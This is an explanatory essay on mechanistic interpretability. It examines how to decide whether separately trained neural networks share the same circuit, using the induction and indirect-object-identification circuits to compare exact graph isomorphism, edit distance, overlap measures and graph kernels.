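# Matching circuits across trained neural networks, and how much structural difference to tolerate

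## Circuits, and the claim that separately trained networks share them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by working out the computations inside it. They usually explain a behaviour in terms of a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries it out. Two networks that start from different random weights also end up with different weights after training, but researchers often say that both contain the same circuit. This can mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others, and much of what people hope to get from interpretability depends on which of these is true.

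### A network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the text. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, MLP layers process the information at a single position, and both add their results to the stream. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

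This can be described as a computational graph in which each component is a node and an edge runs from one component to another wherever the first's output can influence the second's input. Every component writes to a stream that all later components read, so each node has an edge to every later node. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an automatic policy to prune such graphs, counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that is still a standard test subject.

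A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, and researchers choose how fine its nodes are. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the circuits programme, uses features as nodes and the weights between them as edges. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to a nameable property of the input, such as a curve. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses whole attention heads as nodes and acknowledges that this is coarser. Anyone comparing circuits has to settle the level of detail first, because the same mechanism drawn at two levels gives two graphs of different sizes.

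### The induction circuit

The best-studied circuit in language models, the induction circuit, is small enough to understand as a whole. It completes [A][B] … [A] with [B]. For example, if a text contains "green ladder" and "green" appears again later, a transformer with this circuit will favour "ladder" as the next word.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers do this together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends at each position to the position just before (gives it most of the weight when gathering information) and copies the token there into the current position. The stream at "ladder" then carries a tag recording that "green" came before. The later one, the induction head, compares the second "green" with the tags, matches the one at "ladder", attends to that position and raises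 the logit of "ladder". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer is not enough, because "ladder" and the second "green" have no information in common to match until the tag is added.

As a graph the circuit has four nodes: the embedding E, the previous-token head P, the induction head I and the output O. It has four edges:

- E to P carries the identity of the preceding token.
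- P to I carries the tags against which the induction head matches.
- E to I carries the current token, which the head compares with the tags, and also the token it will copy.
- I to O carries the raised score for the prediction.

Four nodes in a fixed order allow six forward edges, and the circuit omits two of them, E to O and P to O. Both exist in the full network through the residual stream. Omitting them assumes that induction does not need them, which has to be tested empirically.

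### Patching and ablation

The weights do not come with the circuit marked on them. Researchers find it by interfering with the network while it runs. The main tool is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. (The same technique goes by "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation", which makes the literature harder to read than it should be.)

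*PatchLens* (2026) describes an example with three runs. The network first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but researchers replace the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, that information is elsewhere. In practice, researchers repeat this across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

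Patching a whole activation tests a node, so to test edges, Wang, Variengien and their co-authors introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen paths to chosen receivers and recomputes the later layers as normal. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. Testing tens of thousands of edges separately this way takes a lot of computation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes two ways to avoid this. Attribution patching makes a linear estimate of every edge's effect at once, using a forward and a backward pass. Search methods such as ACDC prune edges without relying on that estimate.

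Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the network loses. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suspected that later components rely on the average value of an activation, which would make zero an unusual input. So they replaced each output with its mean over a set of similar sentences, which removes whatever varies between those sentences and keeps what is constant. A third option is to substitute the component's output on some other input.

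In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the induction heads that copy single tokens. Models then began to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have copied word for word, so these heads matter for verbatim copying, as the circuit predicts. But the models could still convey the content, which the paper attributes to a separate kind of head that copies whole words or concepts. An ablation can show that a circuit contributes to a behaviour without showing how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for.

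### Indirect object identification, and how to score a circuit

Much of the later evidence on comparing circuits uses one other task, indirect object identification (IOI). The network is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the right answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

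Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to direct attention away from "John", and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes induction heads, but instead of predicting the next token, their output signals that a name is repeated and indicates where it first appeared. Finding a familiar component in a network is therefore not enough to establish its function there.

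The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, or how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and runs what is left. For IOI, the measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The full network averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, retaining 87% of the network's performance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) fixes edges outside the circuit at the values they take on a corrupted input, and scales the score so that the entire graph would get 1.

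High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is the only one in the network that can do the task. In the IOI study, ablating all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The IOI paper also describes a toy network with two identical routes to the answer, either of which suffices. Each route alone is perfectly faithful, so two careful researchers could extract faithful circuits from the same network that have no components in common.

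They therefore added two criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the network to degrade alike when the experimenter removes the same parts from both, and minimality requires every node in the circuit to matter. Their own circuit passed the easier completeness checks but failed the hardest. In that check, a search for damaging removals found sets of heads for which the circuit and the network differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Any comparison of two networks' circuits compares two extractions, each with gaps of this kind.

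### The universality hypothesis

At the start of the programme, in 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that circuits recur across networks. This was the third of their three "speculative claims": "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four families of vision network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They said stronger evidence would require characterising several features, showing that those same features (and not merely correlated ones) form in many models, and then showing that the same weight structure connects them in each.

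Much of what researchers have since said about universality rests on a looser standard than this demanding structural one. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, and because weights are hard to analyse in larger models, they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. Passing both tests doesn't confirm that a head relies on the four-edge wiring, because other wirings can produce the same behaviour. For example, if the residual stream contains position embeddings (vectors that encode where each token stands), a network can get the same result by arithmetic on positions. Olsson and colleagues were open about this limit, claiming strong causal evidence for small attention-only models but mostly correlational evidence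 for large ones.

The hypothesis remains prominent but has not become much more precise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) calls it a useful heuristic that "lacks operational specification". That seems right, because nobody can check whether two networks have analogous circuits without first defining "analogous".

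### Why component names do not carry over

Within a single network, researchers can compare two circuits well enough by listing their parts and checking how much the lists overlap. They identify heads by layer and index, so head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads, is head 9 of layer 9.

The lists are useless for comparing separately trained networks, because a head's index within its layer is arbitrary. An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads along with their weights does not change what the network computes. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orderings, and random initialisation determines which one a training run ends up with. GPT-2 small trained from another random seed will also have a head 9.9, but Trott (2025) observes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no intrinsic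 reason for it to do the same thing. Two networks could have induction circuits with identical wiring and score zero overlap only because P is head 4 in one and head 11 in the other.

Layer numbers are slightly more informative, since P has to come before I, but P doesn't have to be in any particular layer. Finer nodes do not help either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues that two training runs learn the same features only up to a rotation, so even the directions differ until the two spaces are aligned.

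Components can't be matched across networks by name, so some other rule is needed to pair them. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) pairs each head with the head in the other network that has the most similar attention pattern over a fixed set of prompts. This rule is sensible, but using it means assuming that similar attention patterns are what make two heads the same.

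### What depends on sameness

The practical question is whether an explanation that somebody worked out in one network can be reused in another. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, complains that today it mostly cannot. Researchers have to redo a lot of interpretability work whenever a new network comes out, and more when the architecture or the kind of data changes. Physics pays off because its results stay useful for centuries. In interpretability a few principles and tools survive, on his account, and most of the knowledge resets, which also weakens the economic case for producing it. (He does not think that searching two networks for matching structure is an affordable way out.)

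Olah and colleagues saw the same dependence but were less worried by it. They wrote that if universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and look features up in it. If it is mostly false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

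Whether networks share circuits also matters in narrower cases, such as Bali and colleagues' example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit in that model may look like a discovery about the disease, but it may be an accident of one training run if the same model trained from another seed lacks it.

Induction heads are the obvious reply to Wentworth, since they appear in transformers of many sizes. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) also report a structurally analogous circuit in Mamba, an architecture without ordinary attention heads. But induction heads may be an unusually favourable example. Trott notes that their function is closely tied to token sequences and to the objective of predicting the next token, so training favours them in almost any language model. It would be rash to assume that more specialised circuits also carry over.

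Trott treats shared function as the minimum standard for calling two circuits the same, and lists other ways they might correspond, including position, timing in training and relations to other components. There are four tests for comparing circuits as graphs. Exact isomorphism requires a one-to-one pairing of nodes that preserves every edge and every missing edge. Approximate matching allows a limited number of deletions, insertions or substitutions. Role matching requires paired components to do the same job, so a previous-token head can only be paired with another previous-token head. Functional matching ignores the wiring and requires only that the two circuits carry out the same algorithm or, more loosely, compute the same function.

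## Exact graph isomorphism as the test of sameness

The strictest of the four tests requires two circuits to have identical wiring, regardless of how their components are labeled. Graphs that meet this condition are called isomorphic.

### The definition

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of a directed acyclic graph, in which every edge has a direction and no path leads back to its starting point. Such a graph consists of a set of nodes and a set of ordered pairs (u, v), one for each edge from u to v. Two circuits G and H are isomorphic if some function f pairs every node of G with exactly one node of H, leaves no node of H over, and satisfies this condition for all nodes u and v of G:

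*G has an edge from u to v if and only if H has an edge from f(u) to f(v).*

The "if and only if" makes missing edges count as much as present ones.

Suppose that two networks each contain the induction circuit. In network A the previous-token head is head 4 of layer 1 and the induction head is head 1 of layer 5. In network B they are head 11 of layer 2 and head 0 of layer 6. If f pairs embedding with embedding, output with output, 1.4 with 2.11 and 5.1 with 6.0, the edges correspond like this:

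| Network A | Network B |
|---|---|
| E → 1.4 | E → 2.11 |
| 1.4 → 5.1 | 2.11 → 6.0 |
| E → 5.1 | E → 6.0 |
| 5.1 → O | 6.0 → O |

Neither circuit has an edge from E to O or from the previous-token head to O, so the missing edges correspond as well. The circuits are therefore isomorphic, although their lists of heads don't overlap. Of the 24 ways to pair the four nodes, only this one preserves the edges, because E is the only node with no incoming edges, O is the only one with no outgoing edges, and the induction head is the only one with two incoming edges.

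The labelled version gives each node a role label and requires f to pair only nodes with the same label. Labels make no difference when both circuits are induction circuits, but they matter when a different mechanism has the same shape. Without labels, the induction circuit is isomorphic to any circuit in which one head feeds another, both read the embedding, and only the later one writes to the output, whatever the heads do. Labelling both heads "attention head" is too general to tell these circuits apart. The labels "previous-token head" and "induction head" would distinguish them, but someone has to find out what the heads do before running the test.

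### Comparing two circuits, searching a network, and finding the common part

Three different problems tend to come up under the name of isomorphism:

- **Are two extracted circuits isomorphic?** Both graphs are small, and f has to cover both completely.
- **Does one network's circuit occur somewhere inside another whole network?** This is subgraph isomorphism. Each node of the small graph needs its own partner in the large one, and every edge has to land on an edge. The ordinary version allows extra edges among the chosen partners, while the "induced" version forbids them.
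- **What is the largest part that two circuits have in common?** This is the maximum common subgraph problem, and its answer is a graph of some size instead of a yes or no.

Searching a whole network is uninformative on a transformer's full computational graph, although it sounds like the most useful of these. Every component has an edge to every later one, so any two heads in different layers, together with E and O, form a copy of the induction circuit under the ordinary definition. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs. Under the induced definition it has no copies, because the full graph always contains an edge from E to O, which the circuit lacks. Neither result shows whether the network performs induction. The search becomes meaningful only after somebody has pruned the second network's graph, and it then compares the circuit with another extracted circuit.

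Some researchers now study the common part directly. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues start from two large vision models that both recognise a rabbit and ask how much of the computation behind that recognition the models share. They train a single set of sparse features across the layers of both models instead of running a graph search, so they don't have to pair up existing components.

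### The case for an exact test

Exact isomorphism ignores head indices, which are arbitrary. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives the example of heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 being "noun phrase heads". A paper that reports only this leaves other researchers little to look for in a retrained model, but if it reports a wiring pattern, they can check whether the retrained model has it.

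The test also requires no decision about how much difference is acceptable. If circuit A is isomorphic to B and B to C, then A is isomorphic to C, so any collection of circuits divides into groups that don't overlap. A looser rule such as "at most two edges different" does not guarantee this, because A and C may differ by four edges even if each differs from B by only two.

A positive answer is also easy to check. Given a proposed pairing of k nodes, the checker compares edges across k(k − 1) ordered pairs. That means 12 comparisons for the induction circuit, few enough to do by hand, and 650 for a graph of 26 nodes. An untrusted program could supply the pairing, since the check doesn't depend on where it came from. Negative answers are harder to check. Sometimes a simple count is enough (one graph has a node with five incoming edges and the other has no such node), but in general there is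 no equally short proof that every pairing fails.

The weakness of this argument is that researchers still have to make a judgement about degree when they choose how much detail to include in the graphs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves that choice to the user. For example, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) draws the induction circuit with two nodes, the two heads, and a single edge between them. The version above has four nodes and four edges. A third researcher might split the induction head into its query (what the head is looking for), its keys (what it compares the query with) and its values (what it copies). The embedding would then feed the query and the values, while the previous-token head would feed the keys. All three drawings are reasonable, but no two are isomorphic, so the test could classify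 two drawings of the same circuit as different circuits.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, treat this kind of choice as an experimental variable. Their transformers predict the next step of proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They extract from each transformer a compact circuit that preserves the prediction, a broader graph that adds the surrounding read, write and routing components, and a graph pruned until the loss reaches a set budget. They also vary whether a head's query and key share one node in the two larger kinds of graph. They argue that these choices can change whether two checkpoints appear to share a circuit, so researchers should report them with the claim. Reporting them seems like the minimum for an exact test, because a single edge on the wrong side of a pruning cutoff makes two otherwise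 identical graphs fail it.

### Who uses the criterion

Interpretability researchers often come close to this criterion without adopting it. In 2020, Olah and colleagues required that the same weight structure connect the same features in each model, which is close to labelled isomorphism, though they did not put it in those terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, uses the word "motif" for a circuit pattern that emerges across models and treats such patterns as a hint of universality. Trott's framework describes five ways in which components might correspond, and wiring falls under "relational" correspondence. For example, heads with one function might sit in the layer right after heads with another. Trott notes that induction heads meet this standard by definition, since a head counts as one partly because of its connection to a previous-token head. They are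 therefore poor evidence that shared wiring is common.

Much of the literature doesn't specify when two circuits count as the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) says that "universality" might refer to shared features, neuron roles, circuits or algorithms, and that researchers rarely say which. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups circuits by whether they share an interpretation and rejects wiring as the standard.

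In the comments on John Wentworth's post *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, one commenter takes the strict view that "structures are either isomorphic or they're not", and adds that if they are, people should be able to check the work of whatever program found the match. Another commenter had hoped to use isomorphic structures to detect where humans and machines represent the world differently, but had no idea how to do this and moved to a related project.

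Electronic engineers routinely use exact graph isomorphism to find a known subcircuit, such as a logic gate, in a chip's netlist, which is the full description of its wiring. Ohlrich, Ebeling and colleagues replaced the ad hoc rules that engineers had used for this with a general algorithm based on subgraph isomorphism. This approach suits netlists because they list each part's type and which wires are present, while an interpretability researcher has to infer both. Even in electronics, however, exact matching has limits. *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs* (2025) points out that standard design steps rewrite a circuit's structure while preserving what it computes, so a search for the original wiring can miss a circuit whose function is still present.

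### How hard the search is

In his post, Wentworth briefly considers the obvious plan of searching two networks directly for isomorphic structures, then dismisses it. The plan brings to his mind a sobbing graduate student and "a neon sign flashing 'NP COMPLETE'".

Subgraph isomorphism is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. Subgraph isomorphism includes, as a special case, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to one another, which is already NP-complete.

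Deciding whether two whole graphs are isomorphic appears to be easier. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of nodes, n) or shown it to be NP-complete. *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2015) gives an algorithm that takes about exp((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the previous best bound, roughly exp(√(n log n)), from 1983. *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (2020) describes later algorithms that are faster still when no node has many connections. These differences in running time are unlikely to matter in practice for two extracted circuits of a few dozen nodes.

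Worst-case results are also a poor guide to the difficulty of finding one small circuit. If the pattern has a fixed size k, a program can try every ordered choice of k nodes from the larger graph, which takes about n^k attempts. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting heads, MLP layers, the embedding and the output. A four-node pattern therefore allows about 600 million choices, which an ordinary computer can work through. If labels fix E and O and require the other two nodes to be heads, only 20,592 choices are left. The number of choices grows roughly exponentially with k, so a pattern of 26 nodes, the number of heads in the IOI circuit, allows about 10^56.

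Practical programs avoid trying every possible pairing by building one a node at a time and abandoning it as soon as an edge fails to match. Labels cut the options further. Ohlrich and colleagues report that their algorithm is "very fast in practice for real circuits", even though their problem is NP-complete. *Target Circuit Matching in Large-Scale Netlists using GNN-Based Region Prediction* (2025) trains a neural network to predict where in a netlist to look. This method found as many matches as VF2, a standard exact algorithm, in up to 96% less time. So NP-completeness alone is not a strong reason to give up on exact matching, at least for small circuits with informative labels.

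A commenter under Wentworth's post made a related argument about neural networks. Olah and colleagues had generated families of synthetic images that particular nodes in a vision network responded to strongly, such as boundaries between fine and coarse texture at varying angles. The commenter proposed showing the same images to a second network and finding the node with the most similar responses, then doing the same for the nodes that feed it. In principle, the number of subnetworks to consider might be exponential, but little searching is needed if each understood node has only one plausible counterpart. The commenter said they had no experience with this kind of work, and expected trouble with inputs such as sentences, which can't be varied smoothly as an angle can.

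The arithmetic supports the commenter if there are few candidates per node. With c candidates for each of k nodes, there are c^k combinations, so a four-node circuit with three candidates per node has 81. A 26-node circuit has about 2.5 trillion, although checking edges along the way should eliminate most of them early.

Wentworth replied that the commenter had identified most of the problems with the proposal. He added that activations of single nodes may be the wrong thing to compare, because networks also carry interpretable information in directions that span many neurons and in rank-one updates to weight matrices (changes that respond to one direction in the input and write one direction in the output). This seems to me a better objection than NP-completeness, since a layer contains infinitely many directions and we can't check them one by one.

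This problem affects attention heads less, because the architecture divides each layer into heads. Bali and colleagues pair heads by their attention patterns, which is essentially the commenter's proposal applied to heads.

Matching by responses can also miss a copy, because it may rule out the relevant nodes too early. If it finds a copy, anyone can verify the wiring, but if it finds nothing, a copy may still exist. Another reply in the thread argues that, for alignment, most of the value of an interpretability technique lies in guaranteeing that researchers missed nothing. By that standard, a shortcut that can only confirm matches is worth much less than an exhaustive search. Wentworth instead proposes proving "selection theorems", which would establish what structure training favours in a given kind of environment, so that researchers would know what to look for in a new network. He acknowledges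 that the necessary theorems do not yet exist.

### What the wiring leaves out

A graph records which edges exist but not their weights, and adding the weights makes the test far stricter. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024), which tries to reconstruct a hidden network's parameters from its outputs, compares whole networks this way. It first converts each network to a standard form by rescaling the columns of its weight matrices, fixing their signs and sorting them, which removes differences that don't affect the output. Then it adds up the distances between the matrices. Finding the best possible alignment is NP-hard, so the paper also offers a faster method that matches columns greedily. Comparing weights makes sense when one network is meant to reconstruct the other. But there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to match weight for weight, and requiring it would rule out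 nearly every claim of a shared circuit.

An unlabelled graph omits the signs of edges as well as their weights. In the IOI circuit, Name Mover Heads raise the score of the name they attend to, while Negative Name Mover Heads lower it. Both have the same kind of edge to the output, so the graph doesn't show whether a head promotes an answer or suppresses it.

The wiring also doesn't show what a node computes. *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025), a paper on machine learning with graphs, describes isomorphism and similar structural measures as "relatively strict" and notes that they may ignore the features of nodes. The induction circuit shows how a measure can be strict about structure and still miss a change in what a node does. Suppose that P attends two positions back instead of one. Given "green ladder fell" and then "green" again, the tag recording "green"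 is now at "fell", so the induction head copies "fell" instead of "ladder". All four edges are unchanged, and the label "attention head" still fits P, but the circuit no longer does induction.

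## Approximate matching that allows deletions and modifications

Separately trained networks are unlikely to have circuits with identical wiring, even if they solve a task in much the same way. Approximate matching treats two circuits as the same if a small enough set of changes would turn one into the other. Using it requires deciding which changes to allow, how much weight to give each one, and how much total weight is too much.

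### Six ordinary differences

Suppose network A has the induction circuit, with embedding E, previous-token head P, induction head I and output O. Network B's circuit might differ in any of these ways:

- **A missing node.** B's circuit lacks P, along with the edges E → P and P → I. Either B has no such head, or the extraction method scored it just below the cutoff.
- **An extra parallel copy.** B has two previous-token heads. Both read E and feed I, and either would be enough alone.
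- **A split role.** B again has two heads where A has one, but each tags only some of the tokens, so the circuit needs both.
- **A pass-through step.** Another component, M, sits between P and I and hands on the tags unchanged.
- **A rerouted edge.** P feeds O instead of I.
- **A changed sign.** I lowers the score of the token it copies instead of raising it.

The first five break isomorphism, and the changed sign does too if the graph records signs. The extra copy and the split role produce the same graph, so comparing wiring can't distinguish them. An experimenter could distinguish them by ablating one of the two heads, which would do little damage if one is an extra copy and more if they split the role.

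### Edit distance, common subgraphs and overlap

Graph edit distance is the most general way to add up such differences. Limmer and Kriege (2026), in *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes*, allow six kinds of edit: inserting, deleting or relabelling a node, and the same three for an edge. A cost function C gives each edit a price, and the distance is the price of the cheapest route from one graph to the other:

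*GED(G, H; C) = the lowest total cost of any sequence of edits that turns G into a graph isomorphic to H.*

An edit sequence has to delete a node's edges before it deletes the node, so removing a well-connected component has a high edit cost. Because the definition uses isomorphism, head indices don't matter here either. If every edit has a positive cost, a distance of zero means the graphs are isomorphic.

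The maximum common subgraph measures what two circuits share instead of how they differ. Its size can be counted in edges or, in the induced version, in nodes. Let c be the number of edges in the largest shared part, and e(G) and e(H) the numbers of edges in the two circuits. Several common measures are simple functions of these three numbers:

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
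| Common edge subgraph | c | Everything outside the shared part |
| Edge edit distance | e(G) + e(H) − 2c | The size of the circuits |
| Jaccard overlap | c / (e(G) + e(H) − c) | Which circuit has the extra edges |
| Containment | c / (the smaller of e(G) and e(H)) | Whatever the smaller circuit lacks |

The edge edit distance in the table is the special case that counts each inserted or deleted edge as 1 and each node change as 0. None of the four accounts for how an edge affects the behaviour.

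Researchers mostly use Jaccard overlap within a single network, where c is easy to count. Between separately trained networks, c depends on how the nodes are paired, so an overlap score means little unless the paper also gives the pairing rule.

Jaccard scores also look lower than many readers would expect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for low and high anchors (numbers that pull a model's later estimate toward them), keeping the top 5% of edges in each. Roughly two thirds of each circuit also appears in the other. Two circuits of equal size that share exactly two thirds of their edges have a Jaccard overlap of only 1/2, because the denominator includes the unshared third of both circuits. The paper reports both numbers and says the shared fraction is easier to interpret.

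Edit distance has the opposite problem if researchers scale it badly. Grohe (2024), in *Some Thoughts on Graph Similarity*, explains that comparing graphs of different sizes requires normalisation, such as dividing by the number of possible edges, but warns that this doesn't suit sparse graphs because they all end up close to the empty graph. Circuits are very sparse. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so two 200-edge circuits with no edges in common would be 400 edits apart, or about 1.25% of the total. Somebody could report this as 98.75% agreement. Jaccard overlap avoids this because it leaves out edges that neither circuit contains.

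### What the measures do with the induction circuit

Adding a second previous-token head, P′, to the induction circuit takes three edits, each counted as 1. One adds the node, and two add the edges E → P′ and P′ → I. The larger circuit contains all of the original, and the two share four of their six distinct edges. Rerouting P → I to P → O takes only two edits, a deletion and an insertion, and the rerouted circuit shares three of five distinct edges with the original. But the induction head then receives no tags, so induction fails.

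The same calculation works for the other differences:

| Change to the circuit | Edits | Edge Jaccard | Containment | Does it still do induction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second previous-token head | 3 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1 | Yes |
| P's role split over two heads | 3 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1 | Yes |
| Pass-through step between P and I | 4 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| P removed | 3 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1 | No |
| P → I rerouted to P → O | 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 | No |
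| Sign of I → O reversed | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 | No |

The last row assumes that the graph records signs and that two edges with opposite signs don't match. If the graph omits signs, the change adds no penalty and both overlap scores are 1.

Edit distance therefore counts the spare head as a larger change than the rerouting that destroys induction. Jaccard overlap ranks those two correctly, but only narrowly, and it scores the harmless pass-through step below the rerouting. Containment gives a perfect score to a circuit that has lost its only previous-token head. These hand-picked examples don't show how often such mistakes happen in real networks, but they do show that a measure can fail at any cutoff. In all three columns, a cutoff loose enough to accept the three working circuits also accepts the three broken ones.

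Changing the costs can reverse the result. Limmer and Kriege list four cost functions from the literature, and three of them give three different orderings of the spare head and the rerouting:

- If every edit costs 1, the spare head costs 3 and the rerouting costs 2.
- If only edge edits cost anything, both changes cost 2.
- Under a function due to Bunke, inserting or deleting a node costs 1 and its edges are free, but the nodes that remain must keep exactly the same connections to one another. The spare head then costs 1. The rerouting costs 2, because P has to be deleted and put back with its new wiring.

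Bunke's costs look best here, but they also assign a cost of only 1 to removing P. With symmetric costs, adding a component to one circuit is the same change as removing it from the other, so the distance can't show whether the component was a spare or the only one of its kind. A researcher could treat one circuit as the reference and assign a higher cost to removing its parts than to adding new ones. That would help with the spare head, but it would also assign a low cost to adding a head that suppresses the right answer.

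Grohe describes another way to handle copies, in which the distance stays at zero if every node is replaced with the same number of copies and every edge with all the edges between those copies. This would suit a network that had duplicated its whole circuit. A single spare previous-token head would still count as a difference, because it duplicates only one of the four roles.

Computing any of these distances exactly can be slow. Limmer and Kriege prove that graph edit distance is NP-hard even when both graphs are simple paths with labelled edges. As with isomorphism, this matters little for small circuits.

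### Overlap between real circuits

Circuits for quite different tasks can overlap heavily. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components in Gemma-2 models, keeping the top 10%. Under one extraction method, the Jaccard overlap between any two tasks' circuits was between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. This does not show that the models do both tasks by the same mechanism, because a list of components leaves out how they are connected and what they pass to one another, and many tasks may need the same general-purpose components.

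Comparing edges is stricter but doesn't solve the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracts circuits from different variants of the same task and tests whether a circuit found on one variant works on another. In a Qwen2.5 model, the circuits for two variants of an entity-binding task had a Jaccard edge overlap of 0.46. On one variant, its own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while the other variant's circuit reached only 39%. On the other variant, switching circuits lowered faithfulness only from 108% to 96%. (A score over 100% means the circuit did better on the measure than the whole network.) Because Jaccard overlap is symmetric, it couldn't show that transfer mostly worked in one direction and mostly failed in the other.

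How researchers select components can matter more than how they compare them. Sheng and Fu took the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each of two checkpoints, one dense and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The average Jaccard overlap between the two sets was 0.666 on prompts that both checkpoints solved. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both checkpoints. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, with the graphs and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to about 0.028.

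So most of the apparent agreement came from the tie-breaking rule. But the low score doesn't show that the checkpoints use different mechanisms, because the comparison relies on head numbers.

### Graph kernels and the patch-effect study

Graph kernels compare graphs by counting small patterns, so they don't have to search for the best pairing of nodes. A kernel here is a function that takes two graphs and returns a similarity score. The best-known one, the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel, gives each node a starting label and then repeatedly replaces it with a new label that encodes the old one together with the labels of the node's neighbours. *Global Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (2017) describes how the kernel counts the nodes with each label after every round and compares the counts:

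*k(G, H) = the sum, over all rounds and all labels, of (nodes in G with that label) × (nodes in H with that label).*

The survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) defines the kernel more simply, as the number of pairs of nodes with the same label, summed over all rounds. Counting is fast because the time to process one graph is proportional to the number of rounds times the number of edges.

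Suppose the starting labels for the induction circuit are only "embedding", "head" and "output", and each new label records which neighbours send information to a node and which receive it. Adding a spare previous-token head changes the labels of E and I after one round, because each gains a neighbour. Both previous-token heads and O still match nodes in the original. Rerouting P → I to P → O changes the labels of P, I and O, so only E still matches. One round therefore puts the two changes in the right order in this example.

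After two rounds, no node in either altered circuit matches any node in the original, because even the nodes that kept their first-round labels now have a neighbour whose label changed. Labels must match exactly, so a node with one unusual neighbour counts as just as different as a node with nothing in common. *A Generalized Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernel* (2021) calls this strict comparison a "severe drawback" of the whole family.

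Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, applied graph kernels to activation patching in GPT-2 small. They ran the network on corrupted versions of IOI sentences, restored one residual-stream activation at a time from the run on the clean sentence, and recorded how far the correct name's logit recovered. The graph's nodes are the 120 combinations of layer and token position they patched. The weight of an edge is the correlation between its two nodes' effects across sentences, and each node keeps only its five strongest outgoing edges. These edges show which locations have effects that rise and fall together, which is weaker evidence of a connection than testing it by intervention.

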